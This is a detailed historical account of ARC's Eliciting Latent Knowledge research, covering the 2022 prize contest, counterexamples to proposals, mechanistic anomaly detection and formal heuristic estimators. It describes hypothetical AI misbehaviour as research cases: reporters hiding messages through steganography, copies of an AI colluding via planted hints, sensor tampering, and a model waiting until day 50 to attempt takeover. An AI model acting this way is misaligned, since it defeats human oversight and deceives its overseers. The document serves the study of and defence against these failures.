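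In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, a reader asked why a model twice the size of the human one would catch most of the errors that a model a trillion times larger could detect. The reader argued that it would fail on any attack too advanced for it, so the suspicious correlation would remain. A respondent, evidently from ARC, answered that the largest errors would be the easiest to find and that even a vague guess would remove most of the correlation. The respondent conceded that the counterexample might not extend to a check on which honest translation always scored best, but suspected that it would. This round is therefore much less settled than the baseline one.

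The builder still lost under ARC's rules. In their appendices, Christiano and colleagues sketch three approaches for which they had no clear counterexample, mainly because the approaches were still vague. One combines penalties with imitative generalization. They thought this combination was plausible but less than 50% likely to work. Another uses consistency to shorten the description of the reporter. They were most excited about the third, which is to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent.

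A diamond that is in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. Running the model on many inputs could confirm that the answers fit this expectation. Finding a neuron for each of the two facts, with a strong connection between them, would explain the pattern much more briefly. The direct translator would be consistent because of structure like this in the predictor, while the human simulator would be consistent because it searches for a consistent story. ARC admitted that it could not yet say what a reason for consistency was or how training would use one.

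### The rules of the contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy. An entry qualified for $5,000 if it handled all the counterexamples ARC had already described, even if it fell short of the full standard of surviving every counterexample anyone could think of. ARC reserved $50,000 for a strategy that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered sums in between for promising strategies it already knew and for new counterexamples. ARC deliberately paid for familiar ideas because one of the contest's main purposes was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute.

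ARC summarised the existing counterexamples as nine features of a possible world. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another. The right-hand column below lists an approach that each feature undermines.

| Feature of the test case | Approach it undermines |
|---|---|
| The predictor's concepts differ so much from human ones that translation can be very complex | Penalising complexity |
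| The human Bayes net is much simpler than the predictor's | Penalising complexity |
| The predictor's net is enormous, and each human concept depends on a fixed share of it | Penalising computation time |
| The human simulator can easily reason well enough to match the translator on any question people think of | Penalising computation time |
| The reporter can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true | Penalising use of downstream variables |
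| The predictor's net has a description shorter than that of the human net | Penalising reporters that work with many predictors |
| Some tampering looks completely innocent to people | Training on human labels alone |
| After some tampering, no further action would reveal that anything is wrong | Running experiments afterwards |
| Some undetectable tampering has nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering | Comparing new plans with known tampering |

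The second and sixth features are compatible because a net with a vast number of nodes can still have a short description if the same few laws govern all of them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave retroactive prizes to David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000) for earlier proposals, and listed counterexamples to them. One such idea was to catch hidden tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* answers it with an AI that fixes its next 50,000 actions in advance and installs a device to cut its own power if it departs from them. Changing one action would then stop the AI instead of exposing it, so there would be no visible tampering that resembled the hidden plan. ARC claimed only that such a case was possible and did not estimate how likely it was.

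The standard could also change during the contest, because later entries had to handle any counterexample that ARC posted in the comments. ARC judged entries at its own discretion, under rules it admitted were not fully precise. It did give one concrete example of what would win the top prize. A reader pointed out that an AI undergoing consistency checks might leave hints in its environment for other copies of itself, so that their false answers would agree. ARC replied that its report hadn't really addressed this danger, and that it would definitely pay $50,000 for a proposal if this was the only counterexample it could find.

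### Who won

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries in two rounds. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals that ARC received from 25 people before 14 January. It announces $70,000 for eight people but lists only seven. Sam Marks won the largest amount, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

ARC had received 197 proposals by the time the contest closed on 15 February. Its *ELK prize results*, published in March, announces 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. About one proposal in six won a prize, and the average prize was about $7,800.

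The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Most entries, though, explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they resembled one another more than it had expected. This overlap could mean that ARC had covered the obvious possibilities well, or that people who had just read the same long report tended to think along the same lines.

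### The winning ideas and what broke them

More than half of the winning proposals that the Alignment Research Center lists reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. In the most common version, a second model uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help it more than answers based on a person's mistaken beliefs.

The simplest way to defeat this is steganography, or hiding a message inside innocent text. The reporter could encode information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions people were unsure about. ARC thought these channels were essentially always available, so entries that failed this way got at most an honourable mention. The prizes went to entries that closed the channels, for example by allowing only a few possible answers and checking them for consistency. To defeat these entries, ARC had to suppose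 that the reporter could efficiently hide information in facts the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A builder can avoid questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is plausible, the footage leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any occurred.

Marks's idea was to require continuity. In one example, a series of thieves put up a fake screen in one second, half a second, a quarter of a second and so on, until the tenth is so quick that the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth theft and the tenth, while the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps whenever the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which inserting the word "not" barely alters the state but greatly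 changes the world it describes. Honest answers would then jump more than dishonest ones. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

Several winners tried to limit how much of the predictor the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses what to read, the earlier counterexample, in which a thief first disables the camera, defeats the strategy in much the same way. ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such entries deserved a prize, but most of these entries had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample. Fixing in advance what the reporter reads fails if the predictor stores facts in unpredictable places. Giving the reporter a random selection fails if the human simulator needs much less information than the translator, because any selection that is enough for the translator will probably also be enough for the human simulator.

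A related idea was to compress the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer questions but too little to reconstruct what people would see. ARC replied that the most efficient compression might be to run the human simulator first and store only its conclusions. ARC was not sure this was computationally feasible, since the most direct method would require going through every possible world.

Abram Demski, who later wrote the defence of the builder and breaker game, won a prize for proposing to use the reporter to run hypothetical experiments on the predictor. His method makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the answer to one question, reruns the later computation, and checks whether the other answers still make sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed spot in the predictor. If someone has altered that spot, the reporter treats the alteration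 as a coded description of the hypothetical case and gives the answers a person would expect in it. The method picks this alteration because it is also the smallest change.

Three entries proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and updating an honest reporter a little at each step. Many machine-learning researchers have a similar hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. ARC objected that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of forecasting, which at first has only a small influence on its output. The reporter would need a whole new section to translate it honestly, and adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler.

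All of these strategies failed by the 2021 standard, since ARC could describe a bad case for each. But the cases had become more specific. ARC said that the hidden messages and the efficient compression each required an additional pessimistic assumption. Under the 2021 standard, a strategy fails however unlikely its bad case is, but the extra assumptions would matter to a developer who wanted to know which strategy was least likely to fail.

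### Disputed counterexamples

One recipient of a retroactive prize publicly challenged the Alignment Research Center's reasoning about "hypothetical sensors". Under this proposal, builders would train a model to predict a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then show people the predicted readings of many sensors that nobody had installed. ARC had two objections. The model would have learned only from real sensors, so it might predict something strange when given a description of a non-existent one. And perhaps no sensor would help, because an army of tiny machines could replace the contents of the room and fake the result of almost any experiment.

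The prizewinner answered that another AI could give instructions for building each sensor, and that the predictor could then treat the building work as part of the scene. The prizewinner thought that the range of possible sensors was large but probably finite, and that some tiny sensor would surely detect the tiny machines before they were all active. The prizewinner also said that if ARC believed in tampering that no small combination of sensors could detect, it should give a specific example.

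Under the contest rules, though, the builder had to show that such tampering was impossible. The eighth feature on ARC's list already stipulated that tampering might be impossible to detect, and failing to imagine how this could happen did not refute it. The prizewinner's argument might well be right about real vaults, but winning the round required a proof that some sensor would always work. In March, ARC still said it was interested in cases where nobody can prevent sensor tampering.

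Another dispute concerned proposals to penalise reporters that would help a second model predict human beliefs. ARC's counterexample was a human simulator so thoroughly scrambled that no other model could use it. A commenter on ARC's results post objected that strong scrambling requires an enormous amount of computation. In 2017, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true had taken 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes. The reply was that scrambling multiplies the computation by a constant factor, while the gap between the human simulator and the translator can be as large as the breaker likes. The commenter accepted that this was enough for the contest, but still expected the scrambling to fail in practice.

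ARC did not always have a complete counterexample to a proposal. A winner known as P. argued that another of their entries, based on a model that generates the predictor's internal state from a question and its answer, had no known counterexample. The ARC researcher who replied had at first misremembered the proposal and then looked at the wrong submission. The researcher eventually listed steps by which the method might fail, but admitted that the list was "not yet a formal description". Nobody had made those steps precise by the time the judging ended.

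### What remained open in March 2022

The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy decisions in judging the contest, applied slightly different standards in its two halves, and no doubt made mistakes it did not have time to correct. It warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of an idea's value. It described the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries, but did not publish the entries themselves, so outsiders could check its reasoning about each family more easily than its decisions about individual proposals.

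In its results post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not claim that anyone had solved ELK or shown it to be impossible. When a reader asked in the comments for ARC's overall view, Mark Xu replied that after about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out solving ELK with a simple trick, but had not found anything like a "core obstruction" either. He thought progress was rapid and on track for ARC's forecast for the end of 2022, and put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. Christiano had put it at 50% in the report, but because the two estimates come from different people, the difference does not show that ARC had become more pessimistic.

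Xu also said that ARC was unlikely to settle for an easier version of the problem until it found a counterexample that seemed to show why the original was impossible. It would probably keep going unless its basic intuitions proved wrong or a long time passed without tangible progress. A commenter called this a mistake. Many different models can fit the same data, the commenter argued, so a solution has to assume something about how the model is built, and a method that must work for every possible model cannot make such an assumption.

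## The move to explaining models, late 2022

By the end of 2022, ARC had largely stopped looking for a penalty that would make training prefer the direct translator. Its new plan, called mechanistic anomaly detection, was to explain why the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond in ordinary episodes, then reject any action that leads to the same prediction for a different reason. Christiano described the plan in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* and three related posts.

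The idea came from the ELK report's vaguest suggestion, to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. Christiano and colleagues had also written there that they cared about the causal history behind a reassuring picture. A chair may look the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 because nothing has happened to it, or because someone has swapped it for a lookalike. ARC now tried to detect that difference directly. This was a more modest goal than the one from 2021, since a reporter would answer any straightforward question, while an anomaly detector only signals that something is unusual.

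### The vault, step by step

The method starts with episodes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The predictor's forecasts for these episodes share a very specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras show it consistently from different angles, and it hardly changes over time. The Alignment Research Center wanted to explain this pattern using only the network's weights and its typical inputs, without appealing to the facts that training rewarded accurate forecasts and that real diamonds stay put. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the atoms in a diamond keep their arrangement, so they reflect light the same way from frame to frame.

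If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the forecast footage is unchanged, but the usual explanation for it fails because the atoms did not stay where they were. The picture is stable because the robber built the fake to match it. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not restore the usual explanation, which relies on small disturbances leaving the atoms in place and does not cover someone removing them all. Christiano suggested that if a robber could keep the diamond appearing on camera for the normal reason, one might as well define that as not stealing it.

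A real network probably has many reasons for predicting a diamond, and a few of the training episodes may contain tampering that nobody noticed. ARC therefore proposed a procedure with a threshold:

1. Find an explanation of why the predictor often forecasts a safe-looking diamond in the training episodes.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the probability of tampering, or any other bad mechanism, in those episodes.
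3. Consider every sub-explanation (a selection of the mechanisms in the full explanation) that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the pattern.
4. For a new plan, find the sub-explanation on this list that accounts for the least of the safe-looking forecast. If it leaves the forecast unexplained, reject the plan.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the safe-looking forecasts arise because nobody tries to steal the diamond, 9.99% because the vault stops a thief, and 0.01% because of tampering. If ε is 0.1%, a sub-explanation has to cover 99.9% of the pattern. It can leave out tampering, because the other two mechanisms cover 99.99%, but it must include the vault stopping a thief. The detector therefore rejects a new plan that relies on tampering and accepts one that stops a thief. It works without anyone knowing which mechanism is bad, as long as that mechanism is rare enough.

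The method runs into trouble when good mechanisms are also rare. If successful defences made up only 0.05% of the pattern, a sub-explanation could omit them, and the detector would flag a clever new defence as if it were tampering. Christiano acknowledged that the method might in this sense work too well. He hoped to fix this with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there, whether the vault stopped a thief or no thief came. If a robber fakes both readings, the diamond is no longer their common cause. ARC would look for a sub-explanation that accounts for each reading separately on the new input, and for the correlation between them in training, but not for their correlation on the new input. If one exists, the plan is suspect. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better definition of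 an explanation.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, Christiano conceded that a detector that rejected everything unusual might be useful but would not solve ELK.

He also liked that the method might apply widely. Suppose a model secretly wants to make paperclips. It predicts videos accurately in training because it thinks this is how to survive, then gives false forecasts after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours involve the same parts of the network, but in training the forecasts depend on what the model believes, and after deployment they depend on what it wants people to think. A detector might flag this change in time for people to shut the model down and retrain it.

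### Three challenges

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three challenges: defining formally what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a given explanation accounts for a particular instance of a behaviour. Christiano expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months. He had no simple argument for why finding explanations should be possible, and called this challenge the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

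ARC wanted the definition to use heuristic arguments, which are formal but can be overturned by new considerations. It did not want to require proofs because it did not expect anyone to prove that a complicated simulation keeps diamonds in place. In ARC's example from the Game of Life, two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If they were unrelated, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on about 0.0001% of timesteps, but it does so on 0.01% because of gliders, patterns of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid.

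A model that simulates the grid reproduces the correlation, and a crude argument explains much of it. The five cells that form a glider appear by chance at a rate of about 0.004%, and the glider usually reaches the sensors without hitting anything and sets off both. The argument therefore predicts that both sensors fire together 40 times as often as they would if they were unrelated, which is still less than half the true rate. A new case is easy to check in this example, because one only has to see whether a glider appeared and whether its path was clear. ARC was "tentatively optimistic" that something similar would work for more general arguments.

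Finding an explanation could be much harder in a network with billions of parameters, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave several reasons for hope. ARC needed only an explanation that a computer could check, whereas interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, usually want explanations that people can understand. A formal definition would also make finding an explanation a search problem with a clear objective. If a behaviour of GPT-3 had an explanation with no more parameters than the model's 175 billion, developers might search for it while they trained the model, using about as much computation as the training itself.

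In the Game of Life, an explanation can be larger than the model. The rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation of some correlation might involve a pattern of 250 cells. But such a pattern matters only if it appears often enough in the simulation, so a search that used as much computation as the simulation should find it. Christiano therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He had no strong argument that this holds in the worst case, and no clear counterexample.

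### The Fermat test

Telling mechanisms apart can itself be hard. ARC hoped that whenever two clearly different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, an efficient algorithm can tell which one produced it in a given case. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the hardest case Christiano knew of, which comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime. It takes a random smaller number a, raises it to the power n, divides the result by n, and checks whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

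Suppose an AI had only this test and searched for a prime with some further property that is rare among primes. It might well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a predictor could forecast smiling faces using a computation that gives the same result for happy people and tampered cameras. A search for good-looking plans would then find tampering, there would be no efficient way to recognise it, and in some sense the AI itself would not know that it was tampering.

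Better tests exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which shows that 561 is composite by halving the exponent. Dividing 2<sup>280</sup> by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2<sup>140</sup> by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the only possible remainders for 2<sup>140</sup> would be 1 and 560. But there is no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the better one, and mathematicians didn't find such a test until the 1970s.

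Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could tell apart efficiently, but he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The conjecture covers every possible circuit, and he did not think failing to find counterexamples was strong evidence for such a striking claim.

If the conjecture is false, the strategies in the ELK report also fail, because rewarding honesty does not help if gradient descent cannot learn to recognise tampering. The Alignment Research Center sketched several alternatives. One was to make sensors so secure that protecting the diamond is easier than faking the footage. Christiano was uneasy about this because the most capable AI systems might still "want" to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. Another was to secure the sensors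 against accidental tampering and then look for signs of deliberate tampering. He also considered defining "knowledge" well enough to show that a dangerous system must know what it is doing.

Joe Benton pointed out in a comment that "distinguishing mechanisms" could make a weaker claim, that an efficient algorithm exists for telling two mechanisms apart, or a stronger one, that there is a general method for finding such algorithms. The weaker claim holds for primes, but the stronger one, which ARC would need in practice, is not known to hold for them. Benton doubted that even the weaker claim holds for all mechanisms, but he was more hopeful about distinguishing tampering, which might have special structure to exploit.

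Another reader saw the Fermat example as a lack of capability, not a failure of alignment, because an AI cannot deliberately use a form of tampering it cannot detect. Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to detect the tampering, because if it can predict that an action will look good, it can try actions until one does.

### Objections to anomaly detection

Readers of the first post focused on the word "normal". One objected that the important tasks usually require doing something for an unusual reason. For example, a new cancer drug cannot cure people for the normal reason if nothing has cured them before. Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, even if the cause of the recovery is new. This relies on separating the patient's health from its cause, as the pressure plate was meant to do for the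 diamond. Christiano was more confident in the research direction than in this technique.

Another reader worried that an explanation might fit both the training episodes and a successful theft. The network might use a strange concept that resembles object permanence in training but also covers the robber's fake. Christiano replied that this does no harm as long as some other sub-explanation covers the training episodes but not the theft, since the detector looks for the least favourable one. He asked for a concrete case, which could involve any amount of invented physics, but suspected none existed because the algorithm might work.

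In July 2023, Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, asked Xu about a more specific case, in which an AI checks the date before every action, behaves well until day 50, and then tries to take over. Its reasoning on day 50 looks much the same as before. Xu answered that any explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies.

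By the same reasoning, a detector would flag an AI that had never seen the year 2024. Xu thought this was manageable if new inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. With a million clean samples, a detector that flagged everything new should raise a false alarm about once in a million cases. For inputs outside that distribution, he hoped the detector would treat a familiar method applied to new material as normal, such as adding larger numbers than the AI had seen before. Filan countered that a military command facing its first coup has to think about new problems, and that a description of its reasoning broad enough to cover them might also cover "wait until you can take over". Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

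### What replaced "no counterexample"

ARC kept two parts of the 2021 standard. It still wanted a method that works in the worst case, and said that even exotic counterexamples were extremely valuable to its search. It also still required that honesty not take too much compute, so it cared whether developers could find explanations using about as much compute as training the model.

The Alignment Research Center now aimed for a "decisive" solution, in which researchers state robust assumptions about machine learning, prove that a method has certain properties under those assumptions, and argue convincingly that these properties remove the existing reasons to fear that AI will deliberately disempower people. Under the earlier test, a strategy had to survive the builder and breaker game until people ran out of counterexamples. A proof would not depend on how hard people had looked for failures.

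The new standard was higher, but nobody could yet use it to reject ARC's plan. In 2021 a breaker could defeat a proposal with a story about a thief, while a critic of the new plan had to say what counts as an explanation, which ARC had not yet defined. One reader called the approach unfalsifiable, arguing that if the predictor knows the diamond is gone, the usual explanation fails by definition, so no counterexample is possible. Christiano disagreed, pointing out that ARC might fail to find a suitable definition or be unable to find explanations efficiently. The plan also claims that a model does not know anything odd is happening if every small argument that explains its training behaviour also covers the new case. That claim could be false, but he accepted that it was hard to evaluate before the definition existed.

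Christiano estimated that less than half of the good he expected the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to do would come from decisive solutions. If finding explanations proved impossible in general, ARC still hoped to produce algorithms that worked in practice and a precise goal for interpretability research. He thought that if a decisive solution were clearly impossible, ARC should change how it worked and would have a strong reason to turn to experiments.

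### Experiments outside ARC

Christiano thought existing models were better suited to testing anomaly detection than to testing ELK itself. The Alignment Research Center suggested planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and checking whether a detector flags inputs that activate the trigger. Researchers could also test detectors on behaviours that arise in more than one way. For instance, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the correct answer or because it predicts that the character would lie.

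EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, took up the practical side of the problem. It built on contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that looks inside a language model for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. EleutherAI's more recent *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models trained to give false answers in some contexts. The researchers trained detectors on the models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment, and compared many kinds of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none did so on every task. The researchers could measure this because they knew which answers were false, which they would not know in the case that worried ARC.

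### The forecasts and the missing verdict

In its posts from late 2022, ARC did not assess whether it had met its forecast of significant progress by the end of that year. On a generous reading it had, because it now had a plan divided into separate problems and could name the one most likely to make the plan fail. But it had found neither a strategy that worked in theory nor a case in which every strategy failed.

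Christiano's 25% chance of major progress that would qualitatively change the picture is harder to judge. ARC's work looked very different by the end of the year, but it had moved to an approach already in the report, and most of what the approach needed did not yet exist. His new figure of 20% concerns a single conjecture, and ELK might be solvable without it, so the figure does not show that he had become more pessimistic since giving ELK a 50% chance of being solvable.

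In *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022), 25 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 31% chance that someone would win ARC's top prize, but nobody did.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it had shifted over the past year to working almost entirely on what had been its top candidate. Christiano was blunter in the comments, writing that ARC had started with simple options that avoided philosophical problems and had now "given up on the easy outs". ARC also said it had once hoped that the simplest argument for a pattern would leave out rare mechanisms such as tampering, but no longer believed that this always works.

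ARC does not appear to have published a final assessment of ELK. A reader who later reviewed the 2021 report in a comment under ARC's announcement still considered ELK an open problem. In 2025, ARC discussed a detector that estimates how likely a model's output is to cause a catastrophe, and noted that a smarter model could find ways to fool it. This is similar to the SmartVault problem, and ARC wrote that it believed its research agenda could address it.

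## Formal requirements for heuristic arguments, 2022 to 2024

ARC needed a definition of an explanation for mechanistic anomaly detection, and in November 2022 it set out the requirements for one. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a kind of mathematical reasoning that falls short of proof and lists the desired properties of a program that could carry it out. The paper presents finding such a program as an open problem. Over the next two years, ARC learned that some of these properties were hard to satisfy and that others probably could not be satisfied together.

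### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. When the paper appeared, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many, but mathematicians had long had a good estimate of how common they are. A random whole number up to some large N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so is the number 2 above it. If these events were independent, both numbers would be prime with probability about 1/ln² N, so there would be about N/ln² N twin prime pairs up to N.

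This step is the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, one estimates the average of XY by multiplying the average of X by the average of Y, and revises the estimate when somebody points out a connection. Twin primes have several such connections. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. If x is a prime above 3, x + 2 has a one in two chance of being a multiple of 3, instead of one in three, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes get steadily smaller, and all the known corrections together raise the original estimate by about 30%.

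A correction can also overturn an estimate. The same reasoning predicts N/ln² N pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each such pair is even. Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example, the equation a³ + b³ = c³. Counting cubes and presuming independence gives a probability of 1 that it has a solution in positive whole numbers. This estimate accounts for chance in how the cubes are distributed but overlooks a close connection between solutions. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a small one. There are no small solutions, so the probability falls from 1 to 0.

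The Alignment Research Center wanted exact rules for heuristic arguments, like the rules logicians have for proofs. It did not claim to have invented this kind of reasoning, which the mathematician Terence Tao had described in much the same terms in 2012.

### Heuristic estimators

A proof checker is a program that takes a formal statement and an alleged proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a number, written G(Y | Π), as its best guess at Y. It has to return a number even when the set is empty. One valid proof settles whether a statement is true, but any further argument may change a heuristic estimate. The estimator takes a set of arguments because Alice may have a reason to think Y is large while Bob has a reason to think it is small, and the guess should reflect both. Like a proof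 checker, the estimator doesn't look for arguments itself, so the quality of its guesses depends on the arguments people supply.

This definition admits very bad estimators. One example in the paper takes proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds and returns the midpoint. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. A sensible estimate for AB is 1/4, but the midpoint rule gives 1/2. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

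The definition also allows random sampling, which is more of a problem for ARC. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it very probably outputs 1 on almost all inputs, but the test does not show why, and it would work equally well on a circuit scrambled beyond recognition. For ELK, ARC needed to distinguish between different reasons for the same output. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted "deductive" estimators, which work forwards from a circuit's structure to its behaviour, but they could not define "deductive". Forbidding randomness would not be enough, because a fixed list of random-looking inputs gives much the same results as a random one.

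### Six properties

The paper asks a good estimator to have six properties:

| Property | What it requires | Formal? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant expectations | The estimate of a constant is that constant | Yes |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y | Yes |
| Respect for proofs | Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments people add | Yes, once one has chosen a proof system |
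| Independence of irrelevant arguments | An argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged | No |
| Invariance to repetition and rearrangement | Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing | Yes |
| Presumption of independence | If the arguments give no reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates | No |

The two informal properties rely on judgements about what is "irrelevant" and what counts as a "reason", and these judgements are close to what the estimator is supposed to formalise. The formal properties are stronger than they may look, because linearity and respect for proofs together imply that if two quantities are provably equal, some argument will force the estimator to give them the same value. ARC knew of no estimator with all six properties, and did not claim that such an estimator would necessarily be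 reasonable.

ARC deliberately did not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so a valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone choosing arguments to mislead could do this repeatedly.

Letting two debaters take turns does not fix the problem. The paper describes an infinite series in which a third of the terms are positive and each is twice the size of a negative term. All the terms are then scaled down so that the total is finite. Each argument computes one term. The debater arguing for a large total can raise the estimate more per argument than the opponent can lower it, so the estimate grows without limit. Christiano and colleagues thought this happened only with badly behaved quantities,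 and wrote that if it also happened with ordinary ones, it would call the whole project into question.

### Three estimators on a small circuit

One way to see how close existing methods came is to use them to estimate the average output of a circuit that computes (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)(1 + z<sub>2</sub>), where the inputs z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is 1, because when the product is expanded, z<sub>2</sub>² averages 1 and the other terms average 0.

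Mean propagation, the simplest method, goes through the circuit one operation at a time, adding means at each addition and multiplying them at each multiplication. The first bracket has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0. The method does not account for z<sub>2</sub> appearing in both brackets. For a circuit of logical operations in the paper, it estimates a 30/64 chance of outputting 1, but the true chance is 2/8. It also estimates the average of z<sub>2</sub>² as 0, and because it takes no arguments, a proof that the average is 1 cannot change this estimate, which violates respect for proofs.

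Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of values varies together. The covariance of the two brackets is 1, because they share z<sub>2</sub>, so the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct. Longer chains of multiplication involve relationships among three or more values, and here the method assumes that the values are jointly normal. Its answer can therefore depend on how the circuit is written. Computing z<sup>6</sup> as z³ times z³, with z³ built from z² and z, gives an average of 3. Computing it as z⁴ times z², with z⁴ built from z² and z², gives 7. The true average is 15. The two circuits are provably equal, but the method cannot take that proof into account.

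Tracking every pair is also slow. A circuit with n operations has about n² pairs, and ARC wanted something much faster for large networks. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered a sparse version, in which an argument lists the pairs worth tracking and the method sets every other covariance to 0. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the argument leaves out the pair X and Z, the method estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square cannot have a negative average.

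A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. This is the maximum-entropy guess, which assumes as little as possible beyond the known values. Applying it to all the missing pairs takes about n² steps, as does tracking every pair.

Cumulant propagation extends the method to larger groups of values. A joint cumulant is the part of a group's joint behaviour that its smaller subgroups do not explain. For one value it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three values X, Y and Z, it is the average of XYZ minus everything that the means and covariances account for. An argument lists the cumulants to track, and cumulant propagation sets the rest to 0. On the small circuit it again gives 1, as long as the argument includes the relevant pairs.

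"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" concludes that cumulant propagation has every property on its list except respect for proofs. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. If the sixth cumulant is untracked and therefore set to 0, the estimated average of X⁶ is 1,515. The average of X⁴ is 103, so the estimated average of (100X − X³)² is 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085, although a square can't have a negative average. (The paper prints −8,485 because it uses 100 instead of 103.) With a variance of 1 and an average of 103 for X⁴, the average of X⁶ must be at least 103², or 10,609, so the sixth cumulant can't be 0.

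In this case, no maximum-entropy distribution exists to supply a better estimate. One exists in a related case with six variables, but the authors did not know how to approximate its answer in a reasonable time. Replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0 would account only for the proof that squares are nonnegative. It would also discard the information behind each estimate, and a simple version would violate linearity. ARC later returned to cumulant propagation for random neural networks, where it could compare the method with sampling.

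### The matrix completion bounties

One form of the negative-square problem was simple enough for ARC to offer to outsiders. The covariances of n values form an n × n matrix, which is positive semidefinite (PSD) if no weighted sum of the values has a negative variance. An estimator that has computed only some of the entries needs a way to fill in the rest that keeps the matrix PSD.

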